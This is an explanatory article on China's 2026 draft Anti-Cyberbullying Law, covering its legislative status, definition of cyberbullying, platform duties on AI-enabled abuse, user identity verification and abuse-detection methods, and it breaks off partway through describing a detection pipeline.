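# What China's draft cyberbullying law would require of platforms when abuse is made with AI

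## The draft law and the conduct it covers

The Anti-Cyberbullying Law of the People's Republic of China is a proposed national law against concentrated or sustained online abuse of people and organisations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the text for public comment on 29 July 2026. Its 60 articles would require companies that run social networks, video sites and messaging services to verify their users, watch for abuse, slow its spread, remove it, keep records and report to the authorities. For the worst failures, a company could face a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan (about US$300,000 to US$1.5 million), closure or the loss of its licence, according to Du's *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan* (2026). Some provisions deal with abuse that people make or spread with artificial intelligence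 (AI), such as a video that puts a victim's face on someone else's body.

English-language writers translate the Chinese term, 网络暴力, as either "cyberbullying" or "cyberviolence". The press now uses "cyberbullying" more often, but that word can wrongly suggest that the draft is mainly about schoolchildren. The draft covers abuse of anyone, including companies.

### Where the draft came from and where it stands

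Chinese lawyers were asking for a law of this kind well before the CAC wrote one. Part of the pressure came from deaths that followed mass abuse online. Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2023), a Shanghai news magazine, recounted the case of Zheng Linghua, known as the girl with pink hair. Before her death, she asked her abusers to delete their comments, but they ignored her. She then complained to the platform, without success. The same article quoted Zhou Zhaocheng, the lawyer in the case of another victim, Liu Xuezhou. While collecting evidence, Zhou had found that people were already generating some of the abuse in batches by technical means, to drive up traffic they could sell. In many such cases, a large number of accounts shared one IP address.

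The law professor Liu Yanhong argued in *网络暴力治理的法治化转型及立法体系建构* (2023) that the existing rules on cyberbullying were scattered and badly coordinated, and that they left gaps over who was responsible, what the sanctions were and how a victim could get a remedy. Liu proposed a dedicated statute with supporting regulations. By January 2024 other legal experts were also calling for a dedicated law, according to China Daily's *Experts call for specialized law to be enacted to target online harassment* (2024).

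The CAC wrote the draft with other government departments, which it did not name in its consultation notice, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的通知* (2026). Anyone could send comments by email or post until 28 August. Experts quoted in Cao's *Draft law unveiled to combat cyberbullying* (2026) praised the draft as centred on people's needs and noted that it would be China's first law devoted to cyberbullying.

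A regulator cannot pass a law, however. The national legislature must vote on it, usually through its Standing Committee, which meets every couple of months. A government text of this kind normally reaches the Standing Committee as a bill from the State Council, China's cabinet, and a minister explains it at the first reading. In August 2026, for example, the justice minister presented a revision of the road traffic law on the State Council's behalf (Peng Bo, 2026, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议在京举行 赵乐际主持*).

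The legislature then consults on the text and revises it. After the first reading of a recent bill on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, officials circulated it to central departments, local legislatures and universities, published it in full for a further round of public comment, visited several provinces and revised it article by article, according to the Constitution and Law Committee's *关于《中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法（草案）》修改情况的说明* (2026). A second and often a third reading follow before the vote. The time this takes varies. A bill against cross-border corruption had its first reading on 25 August 2026, and by 6 November, about ten weeks later, the leaders of the Standing Committee had sent it to a vote, as Xinhua reported in *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十六次委员长会议* (2026). The bill on prosecutors' lawsuits went to a vote on the same day, seven sessions after its first reading.

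The legislature has not yet begun reviewing the anti-cyberbullying draft. The law firm CMS, in *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment*, correctly describes the draft as in line with the legislature's 2026 work plan, but the plan commits the legislature to very little. The Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) listed 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading during the year, and cyberbullying is in neither list. It appears among the preparatory projects, beside "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". For these, the Standing Committee instructs the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting, and promises review as circumstances allow.

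Nothing since the summer points to a faster timetable. Xinhua's *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十四次委员长会议* (2026) gives the proposed agenda for the Standing Committee's session of 2–6 November, and the draft is not on it. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, still called it a consultation draft on 11 November in *“十五五”开好局起好步* (2026). As of early December 2026, the July text is the only public version, and the legislature has not announced a date for a first reading. Any of the duties in the draft could still change.

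### What counts as cyberbullying

Article 2 of the CAC's text defines cyberbullying as concentrated or sustained activity through a network against individuals or organisations that infringes lawful rights such as reputation, honour, privacy, likeness and personal information.

Under Article 2, cyberbullying must have a target. People's Daily reports that a blogger used AI to make a video of an invented flood at a motorway toll station and a blueberry farm, and that the video disrupted the response to real flooding. The police punished the blogger under other rules. Although such a video does harm, it would not be cyberbullying under Article 2 because it attacks nobody in particular.

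The target can be an organisation as well as a person. This is wider than the definition the CAC proposed in 2023, when it consulted on the regulation that now governs the subject. That definition covered content aimed at individuals, according to China Daily (2023). A company that faces many hostile posts could therefore invoke the new law, but it would have to show that the posts infringe a right, such as its reputation. Truthful complaints about a bad product should not meet that test, even in large numbers.

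The phrase "concentrated or sustained" (集中或者持续) narrows the definition most. A single rude post by one person is neither, so it normally falls outside the draft, though it may still break other laws on insult or defamation. Draft guidance from 2023 on punishing online abuse, which Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2023) summarised, provided that biased or heated criticism of what someone has said or done is not an insult offence unless it amounts to wanton abuse or malicious smearing. Article 2 of the draft law has no such exception for criticism.

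The abuse must be concentrated or sustained, but it need not be both. It is concentrated when many posts land on one target in a short time, and sustained when it continues over time, even if only one person is behind it. Article 2 sets no number of posts or accounts and no time period for either. Platforms would have to choose their own thresholds, which is one reason critics call the draft too vague.

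Article 2 then lists the activities that count:

- posting, in a concentrated way, content that insults, defames, incites hatred, stirs up antagonism, threatens or discriminates;
- unlawfully posting someone's personal information in a concentrated way;
- continuing online intimidation or harassment;
- other cyberbullying activity that infringes lawful rights.

The draft calls the content described in the opening item "cyberbullying information" (网络暴力信息), and the duty to remove content depends on this term. In the Chinese sentence, the term comes straight after the word for "information", so a strict reader could take it to cover any insulting or threatening content, whether or not people posted it in a concentrated way. Under that reading, a platform would have to delete every insult on its service. That reading also fits badly with the opening words of the article, which confine cyberbullying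 to concentrated or sustained conduct. The narrower reading is better, but the legislature could easily remove the doubt.

The narrower reading also has a drawback. If a man sends a woman a threatening message every evening for a month, that is continuing intimidation and therefore cyberbullying. But it is not concentrated posting, so his messages are not clearly cyberbullying information, and the removal duty may not cover them. The woman would then have to rely on Article 18, which lets a victim notify the platform and then requires the platform to take the measures necessary to stop the abuse.

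Article 3 applies the law to cyberbullying carried out within China and holds organisations and individuals abroad responsible for cyberbullying aimed at targets inside the country. CMS advises foreign companies that run online communication services in China to check whether the draft covers those services.

### Which companies have duties, and what they must do already

Most of the duties fall on the "network service provider" (网络服务提供者), a term the chapter on platforms uses without defining. This is an old problem in Chinese law. In *网络服务提供者的刑法责任比较研究*, a comparative study of criminal liability, Wang Huawei argued that Chinese rules did not clearly divide providers into types, which left their liability uncertain. Wang recommended the German and European approach, which sorts providers by their technical function, whether supplying content, giving access to the network, holding temporary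 copies or storing material for others.

The draft has no such scheme. On its face, the term could include a telephone company that merely carries traffic, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on Anti-Cyber Violence Law* lists internet and telecoms infrastructure among the regulated activities, along with platforms for user-generated content. The individual articles suggest a narrower focus, because only a company that can see posts and accounts can stop recommending a post, label it, or show a user how to block strangers. Article 32 deals separately with internet access, server hosting, storage and data transmission, and bars anyone from supplying these to people they know to be engaged in cyberbullying. In practice, the law is therefore mainly about platforms, meaning services that host their users' posts or carry their messages. Article 21 also requires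 platforms with a huge number of users, or a significant influence on them, to have a rapid-response mechanism, assess risks regularly and publish an annual report.

It is less clear whether the draft law would cover companies that make AI tools. A face-swapping app is an online service, so the broad term could include it, but a duty to monitor comments would have little effect on an app that has none. No article in the platform chapter explicitly mentions these companies.

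The draft builds on the Provisions on the Governance of Cyberviolence Information (the 2024 Provisions), which have applied to platforms since 1 August 2024. The CAC issued them jointly with the police and culture ministries and the broadcasting regulator. Several older laws touched on online abuse, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Civil Code and the Criminal Law, but the legal scholar Liu Deliang, quoted by Fu and Liu (付 和 刘) in Red Star News, considered them too general to apply easily. The 2024 Provisions set out in detail what a provider had to do to give early warning of abuse, deal with it and protect users.

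| | 2024 Provisions | Draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Regulation of four government departments | National law, if the legislature passes it |
| Who can be a target | Individuals, in the version for comment of 2023 | Individuals and organisations |
| Platform duties | Early warning, handling of abuse, protection of users | The same three, with a separate duty on AI-enabled abuse and extra duties for large platforms |
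| Courts | Outside the power of a departmental regulation | Rules on injunctions against abusers and on police help for victims who cannot gather evidence |

### Risk and found content

Some of a platform's duties begin when it notices a *risk* of cyberbullying, while others begin only when it has *found* cyberbullying information.

The first paragraph of Article 13 requires every platform to run a monitoring and early-warning system. The second applies once a platform discovers a cyberbullying risk, meaning signs that cyberbullying may occur. The platform may no longer use recommendation algorithms to push the material, and it must re-check the identity behind suspicious accounts, attach warning labels and take steps such as limiting the material's reach. This paragraph does not require it to delete anything. If views, searches, comments or complaints rise markedly, the platform must also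 report to the authorities.

The AI-specific duty is in paragraph 3 of the same article and also depends on risk. Platforms must do more to prevent AI-enabled cyberbullying, follow the national rules on labelling AI-generated content and improve their ability to trace abuse to its source. When a platform discovers a risk that someone is using AI to make or spread cyberbullying information, or to cyberbully in any other way, it must take "corresponding measures", trace the information and report to the authorities. The draft does not specify these measures, but the obvious candidates are those in paragraph 2.

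This duty is heavier than the ordinary one in two ways. First, a platform has to report an ordinary risk only under certain conditions, such as growing attention to the material. Article 14 adds others: the risk may harm users such as minors, elderly people or disabled people, it may lead to serious consequences such as injury or loss of property, or the platform has come across signs of a crime. Paragraph 3 of Article 13 has no such conditions, so a platform would have to report an AI-related risk even if hardly anyone had seen the material and the target was an adult in no evident danger. Second, the draft requires platforms to trace the origin of the content only when AI is involved. For other risks, Article 13 requires identity checks on suspicious accounts.

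Under the removal duty in Article 16, a platform that finds cyberbullying information must immediately stop transmitting it. The platform must then act against the content or the account behind it, by deletion, blocking, restriction or closure, and must keep records and report. The article does not mention AI, so the same rule applies whether a person or a language model wrote an insult, and a platform that cannot tell which must still remove it.

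A platform can therefore owe either the AI duty or the removal duty without owing the other. Tracing and reporting start once there is a risk of cyberbullying, so a platform may have to investigate an account and pass information to the authorities before anyone has established that cyberbullying took place.

News summaries tend to blur what triggers each duty. MLex's *China unveils draft law dedicated to combating cyberbullying* (2026) reports that platforms must "detect and trace AI-enabled cyberbullying" but omits that a risk is enough to trigger the requirement. Stan's *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (2026) mentions AI-enabled abuse together with "heavy detection and logging duties", so a reader could easily conclude that the record-keeping is required because of AI. In Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026),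 the limit on algorithmic recommendation applies to "abusive content", although under Article 13 it begins earlier, when there is a risk. An equally short summary from the state broadcaster, CCTV News's *预防惩治网络暴力，国家网信办公开征求意见* (2026), keeps the trigger, stating that the platform discovers a risk of AI-enabled cyberbullying and then takes measures, traces and reports, in that order.

Article 31(4) forbids any organisation or individual to use AI to make, copy, publish or spread cyberbullying information, or to carry out cyberbullying in other ways. It names two techniques, the generation of synthetic content and personalised recommendation, so it covers people who use AI only to distribute abuse as well as those who use it to create abuse. Face-swapping and satire made with AI are banned only when they are used for cyberbullying and meet all the requirements of Article 2. Neighbouring items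 in Article 31 forbid registering accounts in bulk and manipulating several accounts to fake comments or votes for the purpose of cyberbullying, whether or not AI is used.

### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. A platform carries 10 million posts and comments a day. A face-swapped video of a student appears on it, and over the next six hours 600 accounts, 200 of them run by software, post 4,000 abusive comments about the student.

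That is 11 comments a minute, enough to overwhelm a student, but only 0.04 per cent of the platform's traffic for the day. If traffic were spread evenly over the day, the attack would make up about one item in 625 during those six hours.

The video first appears as a single post. It may well infringe the student's right to their own likeness, but one post is neither concentrated nor sustained, so on the narrower reading of Article 2 it is not yet cyberbullying information. It is still a fair sign that someone may be about to use AI for cyberbullying. If the platform recognises it as such, paragraph 3 of Article 13 requires the platform to take measures, trace the video and report, possibly before anyone posts an abusive comment.

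The draft leaves the platform to decide when the comments become concentrated, whether at the fiftieth or the five-hundredth. Once the platform has found cyberbullying information, Article 16 requires it to act on all of it, including what the 400 accounts run by people have written. The average is fewer than seven comments per account. Someone who wrote two comments may feel that they were merely rude, and those two alone might have fallen outside the law. They fall within it because of how the other 599 accounts behaved, which that person may know nothing about.

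Whoever made the video to set off the attack has broken the ban in Article 31(4). It is less clear whether the ban covers the 200 software-run accounts. If a language model writes their comments, it applies to the person running them. If a simple script repeatedly pastes one sentence, no AI is involved, and the authorities would have to use the ban on manipulating multiple accounts instead.

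## Verifying who users are

A platform would have to verify users' identities at sign-up and, in some cases, again later. Under Article 12 of the draft, a service that lets people post or send messages must require real identity information at sign-up and refuse anyone who does not provide it. Under the second paragraph of Article 13, a platform that discovers a cyberbullying risk must promptly re-check the real identity behind "abnormal accounts". The draft calls this "dynamic" verification (动态核验), which means that the platform checks an account while it is in use instead of relying on the information given at registration.

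### What the draft adds to the existing rule

Article 12 changes very little. Article 24 (original numbering) of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, already imposes the same duty in almost the same words. In *“网号网证”要来了，会怎样* (2024), an interview with the magazine 南风窗, Hu Ling, who teaches law at Peking University, named that article as one basis of China's real-name system, along with provisions in the laws on e-commerce and telecoms fraud. Neither rule requires people to show their names to other users, so they can keep posting under nicknames as long as the platform has their identity information.

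The Reuters summary *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (Wang and Woo, 2026) says platforms would have to verify users' real identities before letting them post. Article 12 is weaker, since it only requires platforms to make users *provide* the information. A separate CAC regulation on account information, in force since August 2022, requires platforms to authenticate people who register. IAPP's *Public comment sought on draft regulation of online account data* noted at the consultation stage that a mobile phone number or a resident identity number would be enough.

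The repeated check is the new part. Registration shows at best who opened an account, and accounts change hands. Chinese officials call this 实名不实人, meaning the name is real but the person using the account is someone else.

Two other Chinese drafts from 2026 contain the same idea, so platforms may have to check users repeatedly even if the legislature removes the requirement from this one. The CAC issued one of them, a revision of the general rules for internet information services, on 3 July. It would require dynamic verification of users' account information, according to *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (Mok, 2026). The Ministry of Public Security published the other, a cybercrime bill, in January.

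### Three ways to check

Platforms usually verify users by mobile phone. The user enters a number and types in the code that the platform sends to it. As Hu explained, the platform relies on the telecoms operator, which sold the SIM card under a real name and holds the customer's details. The platform itself never sees an identity card. A correct code therefore shows that the person signing in can read messages sent to a SIM card that somebody bought under their own name. The check costs the platform about as much as a text message. It also gives the platform a phone number, which makes it easy to link a person's accounts because most people use the same number for many services.

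An identity card combined with a face check gives stronger proof of who a user is. The user types in a name and identity number or photographs the card, and the platform or a contractor compares the details with official records. The phone's camera then films the user, often while they blink or turn their head, and software compares the face with the official photograph. If the check works, it shows that the registered person was there at the time. But each check costs more than a text message, and a company ends up with the user's name, identity number and facial data. If the facial data leaks, the user can't replace it as they could a phone number. Rules in force since June 2025 also forbid companies to make face recognition the only method where another would serve the same purpose. An attacker who can feed the app an AI face-swapped video in place of the camera's picture may also pass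 as somebody else.

The national identity service moves the check from the platform to the state. The Ministry of Public Security and the CAC proposed it on 26 July 2024, as Gong and Qu recount in *A Deep Dive into China’s Network ID Proposal*, and the Measures that govern it took effect on 15 July 2025. Anyone with a valid identity document can apply through an app, although a parent or guardian must apply for a child under 14. The service then issues two things:

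- a network number (网号), a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person but contains no readable identity details;
- a network certificate (网证), a digital credential that carries the number and the person's identity information in unreadable form.

To register or pass a check, the user presents the certificate, for instance by choosing the service on a platform's login page. The service compares the certificate with its records and sends the result to the platform. Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University, says each authentication works only once, so a thief who copied it would gain nothing, in remarks reproduced by the Yangcheng Evening News in *什么是网号、网证？* (2026).

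Under Article 8 of the Measures, a platform that must verify a user but has no need to keep identity documents receives only the result of the check. If a law or regulation requires the platform to keep document details, the service may supply the minimum, provided the user agrees. Zheng's statement that platforms may not record the information is correct for ordinary cases but too broad as a general rule. Article 10 allows the service to tell a platform a user's age bracket where minors or elderly people are concerned. This could help platforms identify who should receive the draft law's extra protection for these groups.

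However, receiving only a yes or no makes another duty harder for platforms to meet. Article 16 of the draft requires them to bar anyone who organises or incites cyberbullying from registering again. To recognise a banned person who comes back, a platform needs an identifier that stays the same. The network number could serve as one, and the Measures allow people to register with it. But Article 8 refers only to a result, and the Measures do not specify whether a platform may keep the number for this purpose.

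The service is voluntary for individuals and for platforms. A platform that joins must treat users who verify themselves in other ways the same as those who use the service, and it normally may not demand readable identity details from users the service has verified. Article 13 of the draft law also leaves a choice, since it refers to the national service "or other means". Still, the state is steering companies towards the service. The Ministry of Public Security's review of the first year (2026) counted 25 laws, regulations and policy documents with specific provisions on it. Eight date from the past year, and some encourage companies to prefer the service over other methods.

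Enrolment remains low for a country of China's size. By July 2026, 40 million people had obtained a digital identity and the service had carried out 280 million authentications, according to 法治日报's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026). The app had 90 million downloads. China has over 1.1 billion internet users, so fewer than one in 25 can use the service. More than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites already accept it, including WeChat, Weibo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and WeChat uses it for account security as well as for logging in. But if the owners of the 600 accounts in the invented example were typical internet users, only about 22 of them would have a digital identity, and the platform would need one of the older methods to verify the rest.

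| Method | What a pass shows | Cost to the platform | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | Someone controls a SIM card sold under a real name | About the price of a text message | The platform gets the number; the telecoms operator has the name |
| Identity card and face check | The registered person was in front of the camera | A records check and a face comparison each time, plus secure storage | The platform or its contractor gets the name, identity number and facial data |
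| National identity service | Someone presented a valid certificate | No fee, but the platform must build a connection that meets national standards | The platform normally gets only the result; the state service handles the identity data |

### Which accounts are "abnormal"

The draft does not define an abnormal account (异常账号), so it is unclear how many people a platform would have to check. The cybercrime bill offers only a little more guidance. According to Human Rights Watch's *China: Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance* (2026), the bill would require fresh checks on accounts in high-crime areas or periods, or where a provider notices "abnormal operations". The conditions about high-crime areas and periods do not carry over to cyberbullying, and "abnormal operations" is as vague as "abnormal account".

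Some signs that an account is abnormal concern the identity behind it. Dozens of accounts may share one phone number, or the telecoms operator may have reassigned an account's number to a new customer. Other signs concern conduct, such as accounts that were created in the same hour, post identical text or all connect through one IP address, as the lawyer for Liu Xuezhou's family found when collecting evidence. A platform could also go much further and treat everyone who joined in the abuse as abnormal.

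That last reading seems too wide. Article 13 applies the word "abnormal" to accounts and deals with risky information separately, which suggests that a nasty comment alone is not enough. An identity check also establishes only whose account it is, so it helps when the platform has reason to doubt this. It does little about an angry person who is plainly using their own account, except remind them that the platform knows who they are.

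Suppose the 200 software-run accounts in the example connect through five IP addresses, 40 to each. The 400 people use their own phones, but 30 of them are the victim's fellow students and share one IP address on a campus network. A rule that flags any address with more than 20 active accounts would flag all 200 software-run accounts and the 30 students, so 13 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary users. If the operator switched to 200 separate mobile connections, the same rule would flag only the students. Treating all 600 accounts as abnormal would still catch the software-run ones, but two-thirds of the checks would be on people whose identity nobody had reason to doubt.

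Any such rule may miss the account that matters most, the one that uploaded the face-swapped video. Its owner posted once, perhaps from a phone and an account they have used for years, so nothing about the account looks abnormal. The student might reply to hundreds of hostile comments within an hour and so behave more oddly than any of the attackers. A platform that measured only activity could end up demanding identification from the victim.

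### How the checks fail

The trade in accounts defeats the cheapest check, a code sent to the user's phone. Someone who buys an account to abuse people will usually want the SIM card too, or at least access to its messages, and can then enter the code as the original owner would. Article 31 of the draft forbids anyone to cyberbully by trading accounts illegally or registering them falsely. Article 32 forbids people to sell, rent or lend phone cards and internet accounts to anyone they know to be engaged in cyberbullying. The knowledge requirement weakens the second ban considerably, because a student who rents out an account for a little money and asks no questions can claim not to have known what it was for.

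A face check in the middle of an attack could work well against accounts bought outright, because the buyer often cannot reach the original owner. This is the best argument for dynamic verification. Rented accounts are harder to stop, since the owner is still available and can be paid to look into a camera or present a certificate. If the operator in the example had bought 150 accounts and rented 50, face checks might block the 150 bought accounts and leave the 50 rented ones running. The attack would shrink, and the next one would cost more to organise, because rented accounts with cooperative owners would be worth more.

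Software can also run a real person's account. The identity check takes a few seconds, and a language model can start posting right afterwards. No such check can show that the person wrote what later appears under their name. Verification does give the authorities someone to question, which matters for enforcing the ban on using AI to cyberbully.

People whom a platform flags by mistake lose time and may have to hand over facial data to keep using their own accounts. Someone without a certificate, or an elderly person who struggles with the camera, may fail the check. Article 13 has no provision for such cases and sets no period for users to respond. Article 22 requires a platform to give reasons and hear appeals when it restricts or suspends an account involved in cyberbullying. It is doubtful whether a demand for identification alone counts as a restriction. If it does not, users could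 appeal only after they had failed the check and the platform had restricted their accounts.

Users abroad are in an even weaker position, because Article 12 makes no exception for them and many have neither a Chinese SIM card nor a Chinese identity document. The Measures' list of documents that the national identity service accepts includes the passports of Chinese citizens settled abroad, the travel and residence permits of people from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and the identity card for foreigners with permanent residence in China. It does not include ordinary foreign passports, but it ends with "etc.", so the service might accept them. A foreign student in Shanghai who bought a SIM card with a passport can at least use the phone method.

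A second state-backed scheme does not clearly close this gap. In June 2026 the CAC consulted on rules for a "distributed digital identity", which lets people manage their own credentials using a blockchain, a record that several organisations keep jointly. China.com.cn published the notice issuing the final rules on 27 November. The June draft listed much the same documents for individuals from outside the mainland and again ended with an open category. It would have given foreign companies a clearer route than individuals living abroad, because it explicitly accepted proof of identity from a notary or law firm in the company's own country.

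### Redress and deterrence

The main argument for identifying users is that victims need to know who abused them if they want to go to court. An Ranran (2026) reports in *反网络暴力法征求意见，要求平台建立网暴监测识别机制* that Zhou Jiahai, who heads the research office of the Supreme People's Court, has said victims usually struggle to trace abuse and often cannot confirm who committed it. A private prosecution or a claim for damages is of little use if the victim knows only the abuser's nickname. If the platform holds reliable identity information, a court or the police can obtain it. The re-check matters here too, since the name on file may belong to a person who sold the account years ago.

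Identification also supports the penalties on accounts, because the draft's ban on re-registration would do little if an offender could come back with another phone number. Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, told CCTV News in *为网暴“划红线” 首部专门性法律将填补哪些治理空白？* (2026) that the draft's specific duties, including this ban, would stop platforms from using technical inability as an excuse.

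The evidence that verifying users' identities deters abuse is much weaker. Real-name registration had been law for years when Liu Xuezhou and Zheng Linghua faced mass abuse. Zhou Zhaocheng, the lawyer in Liu's case, told 新民周刊 in 2023 that real names and the display of users' IP locations showed only where abuse had happened. He wanted platforms to deduct points from abusive users and supervise their accounts so that they could not carry on under a new name. Article 20 of the draft comes close to this by lowering an account's credit rating after cyberbullying. Yin Bo, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law whom An quotes, thinks the draft still has no adequate way to hold large numbers of participants responsible. Someone who wrote two of 4,000 comments may reasonably expect that nobody will pursue them, even if the platform knows their name.

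The nearest test is South Korea, which from 2007 required large websites to verify users before they could post but let them appear under nicknames. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9 per cent of the total in 2007 to about 13 per cent a year later. Comparing two years cannot isolate the law's effect, but a large effect should have been visible. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down, partly because it saw no meaningful drop in illegal posts.

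Displaying real names publicly does not reliably make people polite either. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website and found that commenters who used their real names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. Commenters chose whether to give their names, so the study does not show that a real-name rule would increase abuse, but it does count against the assumption that people are cruel online mainly because they are anonymous. Many people who join a mass attack think they are in the right and see no reason to hide.

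Chinese officials have some evidence that strict checks curb bulk registration. 法治日报 reports that ticket touts became less of a problem at the National Museum after its booking system adopted the national identity service. The report gives no figures, and the comparison with cyberbullying is loose because museum visitors have to turn up in person, while the owner of a rented account never has to appear after the check.

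### The dispute over anonymity

Critics of China's identity rules worry mainly about the state. *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), by the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19, argues that the national identity service would further restrict free expression and hinder human rights defenders. It covers the 2024 draft of the Measures and predates the service's final rules.

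Human Rights Watch's objections, from March 2026, concern the cybercrime bill, not the cyberbullying draft. The organisation argues that real-name registration lets the authorities identify people who comment online, which invades their privacy and discourages them from speaking. That argument also applies to Article 12 of the draft, because the underlying rule is the same. Its criticism of the bill's police powers, such as barring people from leaving the country, does not apply to the draft.

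Jamestown Foundation's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* highlights the bill's ban on tools that switch IP addresses or control phone cards in batches. These tools help someone run 200 fake accounts, but a dissident may also want to hide an IP address, and the ban would affect both.

The government responds that the national identity service protects privacy. In its official explanation of the 2024 draft, it stressed that people would apply voluntarily and would no longer need to give platforms their identity details in readable form. It also acknowledged that platforms had been using the real-name requirement as a pretext to collect and keep more personal data than they needed. In its review of the first year, the Ministry of Public Security described the aim as 实名不显名, a real name that is not shown.

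This is a good reply as far as companies are concerned, because a platform that never receives an identity number cannot leak it. Leaks are a serious concern here because the law is partly about people who publish others' personal information. In South Korea in 2011, hackers took the data of some 35 million users of two popular services. The national service leaves far fewer copies of the data than face checks by hundreds of separate companies, but it also creates one very attractive target.

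The identity service does not resolve the objection about the state. It must receive a platform's request to confirm an identity, and that request can show that a particular person used a particular platform at a particular time. Article 9 of the Measures bars the service from using the data for anything except identity checks without the person's separate consent, unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. Article 25 of the draft law obliges platforms to assist departments that are gathering evidence. Neither text requires officials to get a court's approval before connecting a nickname to a name. Requiring that approval would still let victims find out who attacked them, and it would partly address the critics' main concern.

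## Detecting abuse and coordinated attacks

The first paragraph of Article 13 would require every platform to have a monitoring system that includes a library of the features of cyberbullying, a library of typical cases and an early-warning model. Platforms would have to combine AI and other technical tools with human review. Under Article 15, each platform would also have to write detailed rules for classifying and identifying cyberbullying information on its own service, following official categories that the CAC and other ministries are to set.

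### What a platform would have to build

The 2024 Provisions already require much of this. Platforms must classify abuse, detect it with AI, keep sample cases and give early warning, according to China Daily's *Regulation to target online insults, rumors* (2024). The big platforms presumably have some version of each component, but the draft defines none of them.

A feature library (特征库) would hold the signs that software uses to recognise abuse. It should include insults and their disguised spellings, digital fingerprints of pictures already used against a victim, and patterns of behaviour such as dozens of new accounts naming the same person. One part could resemble the method in *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025), which pairs a list of toxic words with a "homophone graph", a network linking Chinese characters that sound the same, so that software can trace a disguised insult back to the original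 word.

The case library would store whole incidents, with the original post, the comments and their times, the accounts involved and the platform's decision. It should include heated arguments that turned out not to be cyberbullying, because a model trained only on attacks cannot learn to tell them apart from cyberbullying. *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (Zhu, Zou and Wu, 2025) is the closest research equivalent. It collects 415,463 comments on 195 events from Douyin, Weibo, Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, and classes 86 of the events as cyberbullying and 109 as normal.

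An early-warning model estimates whether an attack is coming. *基于语义不一致性的网络暴力舆情预警方法* (Ye Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that measures how far the topics of a discussion drift apart and issues a warning when that distance jumps. In a simulation on Weibo data from July to September 2022, the method issued warnings up to 36 hours in advance. Its average warning accuracy was 76.57 per cent and its coverage was 60.92 per cent, so it missed about four events in ten.

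Zhu and colleagues forecast abuse more directly, with models that used the number of offensive comments in each of the past five hours to predict the number in the next hour. The best model was off by 1.2 comments on average. Its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was about twice that, so some predictions were much further off. An average over all hours is also a poor measure of how well the model predicts sudden jumps, which would matter most to a platform.

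As of early December 2026, the CAC does not appear to have published the categories that Article 15 refers to, or a technical standard for the libraries and the model. It has no duty to publish the categories until the law is in force, and Article 8 only encourages the development of standards. Article 15 makes the government responsible for the classification standards and leaves platforms to fill in the details, although CCTV News reported that platforms must establish the standards. Officials might consider the criteria in Article 23, which requires departments to classify cyberbullying by type, number of participants, reach and degree of harm.

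Without the categories, a platform cannot be sure its rules are right. At a seminar in late 2024, legal staff from Douyin complained that there was no clear standard for how large an attack must be and that abuse was hard to tell from reasonable criticism, An reports. Law professor Yin Bo told An that such difficulties were real, but he thinks the draft demands a routine system for controlling risk and does not hold platforms to an unrealistic absolute standard. That is a fair reading of Article 13, which requires a platform to build the system and strengthen its monitoring but sets no minimum share of abuse that it must catch.

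### Why the target matters more than the post

Most filters judge one post at a time, which is not enough for Article 2 because a single comment cannot show whether abuse is concentrated or sustained. Zhu and colleagues likewise note that thousands of offensive comments aimed at one person within a short time can be devastating, even if one such comment may be no great problem.

The comments in a mass attack may also look mild. Li Bencan (2025), in *网络暴力犯罪处罚范围的教义学建构*, argues that much of what people write in these attacks is emotional but only weakly unlawful, or not unlawful at all. "You should be ashamed of yourself" is an ordinary comment to a stranger online, but a student who receives it 4,000 times in an afternoon is in a very different position. A filter strict enough to catch that sentence everywhere would also flag many ordinary arguments.

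A platform therefore has to count abusive comments by target. *SCCD* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected and labelled 677 Weibo threads. Bullying comments made up 39 per cent of all comments in the threads classed as cyberbullying and 2.8 per cent in the others. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller gap, with offensive comments making up 25.8 per cent of comments in cyberbullying events and 8.9 per cent in normal ones. The two teams chose their material and defined abuse differently, so a threshold that works on one dataset could fail badly on the other.

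Zhu and colleagues propose two rules for recognising an incident. One applies when the offensive comments in a single interval, such as an hour, exceed 5 per cent of all comments so far. The other applies when offensive comments make up more than half of all comments in at least five intervals. The 5 per cent rule can give false alarms at the start of an event. If a news story draws 100 comments in its first hour and nine are offensive, which is about the normal rate in their data, the rule would count it as an incident. Requiring a minimum number of comments would prevent this but would delay the warning.

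Chinese experts differ over how strictly to apply the definition. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told CCTV News that the words "concentrated or sustained" usefully separate out one-off cases. Yin warned in An's article against reading "concentrated" too strictly, because abuse can build up slowly from scattered acts of "micro-violence" (微暴力). A platform can accommodate both views by counting acts of abuse over periods of different lengths.

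### A detection pipeline

The draft prescribes no design, but one that fits Article 2 could work in four steps:

1. A classifier gives each post or comment a score for how likely it is to be abusive and flags those above a threshold.
2. The system works out whom each flagged item is about and counts the items per person, both over an hour and over a month.
3. It checks whether the accounts behind those items appear to be acting together.
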